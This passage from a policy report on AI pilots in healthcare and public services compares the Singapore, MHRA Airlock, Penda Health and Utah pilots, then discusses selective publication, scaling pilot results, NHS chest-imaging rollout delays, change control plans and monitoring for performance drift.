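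| Setting | 17 applications, tested without live production data | Simulated and real consultations | Primary care clinics in and around Nairobi | Prescription renewals |
| Users | Mostly simulated or past cases | Clinicians, whose notes the test did not affect | Clinical officers, with their training described | Patients, with physicians reviewing |
| Comparator | Varied, such as specialists' answers | The same tool without safeguards | Officers without the tool | Physicians who reviewed the AI's decisions |
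| Numbers | A few hundred cases in most tests | 100 simulated and 580 real consultations | 39,849 visits, then 9,691 patients | Percentages in press coverage, without the number of cases |
| Failures | Organisers did not see the results | 20 percent of live notes out of scope with both safeguards | Errors in notes, treatment failures and serious events | Disagreements, rated by severity |
| End of trial | Testing in March and April 2025 | Programme ended in March 2026 | Trial reached its planned size and was not extended | Phases end at set patient numbers; either side can end the agreement |
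| Interests | Tester separate from developer and deployer | TORTUS sells the product and ran the test | OpenAI funded the first study; outside researchers led the trial | Reviewers worked for Doctronic |
| Decision | 16 applications were already live | Results informed the regulator's guidance | Organisers chose not to extend the trial | State refused to suspend the pilot |

Penda's two studies are the most useful to other clinics, which could compare their staff and patients with Penda's and recalculate the main result. The Airlock figures are also detailed, but they include no comparison with doctors' own notes.

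Singapore's report covers its methods well but its results poorly. Utah's agreement sets out the rules in unusual detail, but the published percentages are hard to assess without the number of cases.

The decision row is the weakest because only Utah's entry concerns whether a system should stay in use, and the state made that decision before it had published five months of results.

### The price of confidentiality

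Secrecy has a practical justification. A company that expects bad results to reach its competitors may refuse to take part, or may submit only its safest product. Singapore's pilot probably attracted more deployers because it kept results even from its own organisers.

As a compromise, NIST published scores without naming the applications and planned to release anonymised dialogues after each round of tests. This works when the task is planning a meal, which any chatbot can attempt, but much less well in a sector pilot, where a description of the task often reveals who the participant is. An airport chatbot in Singapore, for example, would be easy to identify.

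Confidentiality lets participants publish only their good results. Suppose 40 vendors each test a tool on 100 cases, and every tool has a true failure rate of 5 percent. By chance, about ten of the vendors will see three failures or fewer. If only those ten publish, the average published failure rate will be about 2.4 percent, less than half the true rate, even though every vendor reported its result accurately. A buyer who reads all ten reports will be more confident than one who reads a single report, but will underestimate the failure rate just as much.

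A programme's organiser can prevent much of this without naming anyone by registering each pilot at the start, setting a date for the results, and publishing how many pilots finished and the full range of failure rates. In the example, buyers would learn that 30 other vendors had done worse. To do this, Singapore's organisers would have had to ask each tester for one agreed figure, and the range of failure rates would have meant little because the applications were as different as an airport chatbot and a hospital summariser.

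There are good reasons to keep individual test questions secret, since developers could train their models to answer them. Keeping the methods secret as well is harder to defend, because if the metrics are hidden, nobody outside can tell what a good result means. In August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The administration has since declined to produce key documents, despite its agreement with a nonprofit after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

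How much a pilot can keep secret should depend on who bears the risk. A company that tests a chatbot on invented questions endangers no member of the public, so it has a fair claim to keep the results private. When a pilot renews real prescriptions, patients accept some of the risk and later patients will rely on what the state learns. Its organisers should therefore publish the number of cases, every serious failure and the decision they made, even if the vendor objects. A vendor that refuses these terms can still test on past cases but should not get access to patients.

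## Moving from a pilot to wider use

A hospital that reads a thorough report of another hospital's pilot still has to work out whether the tool would perform as well on its own wards. The hospital that ran the pilot faces the same question if it wants to expand from two wards to thirty. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the UK's national commission on AI in healthcare warned that AI products may perform differently across settings because they depend on local data, workflows and people.

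### What has to stay the same

A pilot's result applies to wider use only if the model and its instructions, the mix of cases, the users' skill and the surrounding support stay roughly the same.

The model can change without anyone on the ward noticing. Developers in the AI Airlock told the MHRA that the models they buy from other companies can change what a product does in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. Stanford replaced its entire tool for drafting discharge summaries six months after the pilot ended, so the pilot's figures on errors and burnout apply to software its doctors no longer use.

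A different mix of cases can change the result even if the software stays the same. Suppose a tool finds 98 percent of large lung tumours and 70 percent of small ones. In a pilot where nine in ten tumours are large, it finds 95.2 percent overall. If the hospital extends it to a clinic where seven in ten are large, it finds 89.6 percent. Octopath, the Airlock product that counts dividing cells, found about 91 percent of what it should have, a measure called sensitivity. Its sensitivity varied notably from week to week, which MHRA attributes to a changing population. Some of the variation may also have been chance. With 50 positive cases a week, a tool with a true sensitivity of 91 percent would score between about 83 and 99 percent in most weeks.

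Users' skill tends to fall as a tool spreads beyond the people who trained on it. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NHS site that wanted to ensure staff were trained before they used its new AI tool. The imaging system did not control access for individual users, so the site decided to keep a training log for its diagnostics staff. The site recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

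Support is the hardest pilot condition to copy because few reports list all of it. Penda Health's first study of AI Consult tested the tool together with coaching and rankings. In the NHS imaging programme, suppliers' experts often joined the hospitals' planning meetings, which a supplier may not be able to do once it has many customers.

A short shadow run at the new site would cheaply test the model on local cases. Testing how people use it and how well the support works also requires a period of closely monitored live use.

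### Volunteers, extra staff and close attention

Most pilots start with people who want to take part. Suppose 50 volunteers each save 20 minutes a day with a drafting tool, and their employer then buys it for all 1,000 staff. If 200 of them are as keen as the volunteers and also save 20 minutes, but the other 800 save only five, the average saving is eight minutes, less than half of what the employer may have budgeted for based on the pilot.

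Pilots tend to have a project manager, an analyst and an engineer on call. The business case may leave out their salaries. Their work also improves the pilot's results. If a scanner stops sending images to the tool one morning, somebody on the project will probably notice by lunchtime, whereas in routine use the fault could last until a doctor complains. Staff who know that researchers are counting their mistakes are also likely to check the output more carefully than they will a year later.

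The chief executive of Newton's Tree, which monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says the company has found that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such monitoring, but the claim is plausible.

Some pilots produce worse results than routine use would, because staff are still learning the tool or are doing the work twice, once with it and once without. An organisation therefore can't estimate routine performance just by subtracting a fixed percentage from the pilot result. It would learn more by running the last stage of the pilot under ordinary conditions, with staff who did not volunteer, the usual help desk and no project manager.

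### AI for chest imaging in the NHS

England's programme to introduce AI for chest imaging shows how much work is needed to bring a tool into use after it has been chosen. In July 2023 the government launched a £21 million fund for 12 regional imaging networks, which covered 66 of the 124 acute trusts (the NHS organisations that run general hospitals). The tools analyse chest X-rays or CT scans, prioritise urgent ones and flag possible signs of disease, including lung cancer. Staff must finish their own assessment of a scan before they look at the tool's.

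Ramsay, of University College London, and colleagues studied ten of the networks between March and September 2024. They carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The programme was running well behind its timetable:

| Step | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | By November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
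| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Trusts using the tools | 66 in the programme | 24 by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025 |

Eighteen months after the planned start, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools.

Buying the AI systems caused some of the delay. Each network received between four and nine bids, and panel members complained of long, technical documents that they did not feel qualified to judge. Sixteen suppliers bid, but only two won contracts in the ten networks. Losing bidders asked for feedback, alleged bias and in some cases brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, and resolving this took several more weeks.

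After that, each trust had to connect the tool to its own imaging systems. One network already used the same systems across all its trusts, so it could do much of this work once. Another decided to standardise its systems during the programme, which may help with future tools but delayed this one. Trusts also had their own safety and data protection forms, and many would not or could not accept anyone else's. Some approval committees did not meet often. At one trust, a safety officer joined an extended project meeting to go through the hazards, and approval came faster.

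Pressure on radiology departments was the reason for buying the tools, but it also left staff little time to introduce them, especially in winter. Interviewees thought dedicated project managers made an important difference. Where a trust had none, clinicians did the work on top of their usual jobs, or network staff tried to cover several trusts at once.

Hardly any of this concerned how well the tools read scans, the main thing a pilot at one hospital would have measured. The original timetable allowed five months from the fund's launch to first use, which was probably never realistic. Project teams also used some of the extra time well, testing the tools on old scans and then running them in shadow mode.

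The study may understate the difficulties. Two networks did not take part because they lacked capacity, and one of them was having extensive trouble with the programme. Ramsay and colleagues also warn that their lessons may apply less to hospitals that buy AI without special funding. Because of the delays, they could not study everyday use or any effect on patients. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* describes a follow-up evaluation of the tools' impact and costs and the experiences of patients and staff.

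### Agreeing on updates in advance

In a rollout this slow, the last hospital may receive a different version of the tool from the first. Under medical device law in Great Britain, a "significant" change to a certified device can require a new assessment, but the guidance on what counts as significant is old and hard to apply to AI. To be safe, a manufacturer may resubmit every small improvement, which makes patients wait longer for it. Otherwise, it may release an important change that nobody outside the company has checked.

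A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid both problems. The maker and its assessor (in Britain an approved body, which certifies medical devices) agree in advance which updates the maker may release without a new assessment. The plan states what can trigger an update, which tests the new version must pass, how the maker will track versions, and how it will restore the previous one if something goes wrong.

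NHS England drew up such a plan for the Airlock for Safe Summarisation, its tool for discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying model and monitoring settings. Each kind of change has its own triggers and required evidence, and a person must sign it off. The team monitors the tool for invented content, statements the record doesn't support, and missing information. A new version must meet the limits on these same measures before it replaces the old one. This is sensible because an update approved on different measures could pass every test and then trigger monitoring alerts after release.

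The Airlock's main finding about these plans is that the type of technical change does not determine how much the change matters. For Safe Summarisation, switching to a new model might be a minor change if the model is from the same family, but a major one if it reasons differently. The developer of DeepX, which assesses skin lesions, could make the product riskier without changing its software by having clinicians confirm fewer of its results. MHRA therefore recommends judging a change by how it affects the tool's clinical role, autonomy and human checks, among other things.

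It also recommends accounting for cumulative change. If a badly written plan lets each update lose up to half a point of sensitivity compared with the previous version, ten updates can lose five points without breaking the rule. The maker should compare every version with the one tested in the pilot, and also needs fresh test cases from time to time, because developers who use the same ones for years will end up tuning the product to them.

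Draft UK regulations published in 2026 would allow these plans, but only for products that an approved body must certify, which excludes Class I devices and general laboratory tests. PANProfiler, the bowel cancer software, is one of these excluded tests, although its developer had the kind of update that a plan could cover, a new version that performed better and had the same purpose and risk class. The rules do not cover note-takers that are not medical devices, but a hospital that buys one can still write similar terms into its contract, including advance notice of a new model and the right to refuse it.

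### When a drop in performance matters

Post-market monitoring means checking a product's performance and harms after it has gone into general use. Regulations made in 2024 require more of it from makers of medical devices in Great Britain. But an AI tool can get slightly worse every month without causing an identifiable incident. According to the MHRA, the requirements are still based on the assumption that changes in performance are discrete and detectable, and regulators usually act after such an incident.

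Suppose a tool's sensitivity for lung cancer falls from 95 to 94 percent. If a hospital compares 500 patients with cancer from before the change with 500 from after it, the tool finds 475 in the first group and 470 in the second. Even if sensitivity had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly half the time. With 20,000 patients in each period, the tool finds 19,000 and then 18,800, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. By the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial, an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop requires about 8,200 patients with cancer in each period. If 1 percent of scans show cancer, the hospital would need more than 800,000 scans in each period.

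So a national programme could detect the drop and a single hospital could not, although in both places the tool would miss one more cancer for every 100 people who have the disease. Whether anyone should act depends on more than that percentage. If radiologists read every scan themselves and spot nine in ten of the tumours that the tool newly misses, the 200 extra misses in the national programme fall to 20. The same update might also have halved false alarms, which would spare many healthy people a follow-up scan.

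The drop could also be much larger for some patients than the overall figure suggests. If sensitivity stays at 95 percent for nine-tenths of patients and falls to 85 percent for the rest, the overall figure is still 94 percent. Participants in the DeepX workshop discussed this danger for skin tones that are rare in British data, and asked how to correct a tool for one group without making it worse for another.

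Rare diseases present the opposite difficulty, because a serious decline may be undetectable. Detecting a fall from 95 to 85 percent takes about 140 patients in each period, so a clinic that sees 40 a year would need three and a half years of data after the change. Eye2Gene, which helps to identify inherited eye diseases, has this problem too. Genetic tests are also inconclusive for many of these patients, so there may be no known correct answer to compare with the tool's.

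The MHRA recommends that makers justify their thresholds on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and monitor subgroups separately where the differences matter clinically. A hospital could set two thresholds for its chest imaging tool. If performance fell by one point, or the tool missed three cancers of the same kind, a radiologist would review the cases. If performance fell by five points, or there was any sign that the tool was failing one group of patients, the hospital would suspend the tool while investigating, even if the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

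### Ending a pilot

Some pilots go on for years because nobody has to make a decision. More data always seems worth having, and stopping can look like admitting the money was wasted. The Smart Check team wanted perhaps another 12 months when Amsterdam's alderman ended the project, and firms told the FCA about trials that show promise but never lead to use. A pilot that never ends either keeps a working tool from everyone outside it or keeps exposing the people inside it to the risks of one that doesn't work.

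Other pilots become permanent for the same reason. The contract renews, new staff never learn the old way of working, and managers reassign the hours the tool saved to other work. By the time anyone looks at the results, withdrawing the tool would cause more disruption than the evidence seems to justify.

Before the pilot starts, the organiser should specify who will decide whether to move to wider use, when they will decide, and what happens if they don't decide by that date. In most pilots, the tool should be switched off if there is no decision, because its supporters then have to make their case before the deadline. This only works if the organisation can still do the job without the tool, so a hospital should not let its typists go while it is testing an AI note-taker.

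### Singapore's Starter Kit and sandbox

Singapore quickly turned its assurance pilot into guidance. When the pilot ended, IMDA consulted on a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing LLM applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the kit then covered four risks: invented content, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. The foundation also planned to build the pilot's findings into its open-source testing toolkit. The continuing sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, also considers effects on health and safety, lack of human oversight and breaches of regulation, according to an OECD entry updated in May 2026.

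Tests in the sandbox last up to three months and lead to a published case study or report, but not to regulatory approval. An application must also add something new to what the organisers know. That rule makes sense for a programme that is developing methods, but it might exclude a second hospital that wanted to repeat Changi General Hospital's test on its own reports. A repeat would show whether the first result holds at another hospital.

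The kit passes on what testers learned about how to test. It can't show that applications which pass its tests cause less harm, because the pilot's organisers never saw the results. Guidance can also repeat a pilot's mistakes, as the kit does with the miscalculated number of prompts.

### From the Airlock to national policy

Turning pilot results into guidance has taken longer in Britain. The most consistent complaint from participants in the Airlock's second phase was that they wanted clearer guidance from it. The MHRA states that the Airlock's reports are not formal guidance, so a manufacturer can't rely on them as the regulator's position.

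The phase 2 report, published in June 2026, recommended legal provisions for change control plans and guidance on what they should contain. The Airlock had shared its findings with the national commission, which published its own recommendations on 10 September. The commission wanted regulators to monitor AI devices throughout their working life, and the public to be able to look up safety information about a device, including incidents. It also proposed staged authorisation, in which a new product would enter use under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through its results. MHRA compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. The supervised stage needs an end date as much as a pilot does, because otherwise a product could remain in it for years while more and more hospitals came to depend on it.

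The Airlock was only one influence on the commission, which gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. When the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October, the regulator promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, according to MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). A timetable for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

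Applications for the Airlock's third phase opened the same day. This phase has three years of funding and starts with post-market monitoring and overseeing devices throughout their life. Academics and other developers can apply as well as manufacturers. The MHRA planned to select the first participants in November, but its Airlock page still listed none after 23 November. On that day, the MHRA launched a separate Airlock for AI in mental health with NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments.

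Continuous monitoring will also depend on hospitals. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems for it. The chest imaging programme gives reason to doubt that it does. To receive their funding, trusts had to supply figures from before they introduced the tools. They were then meant to report every six months. Seven of the ten networks had trouble producing the data quickly, often because it was held in separate systems that staff had to link by hand.
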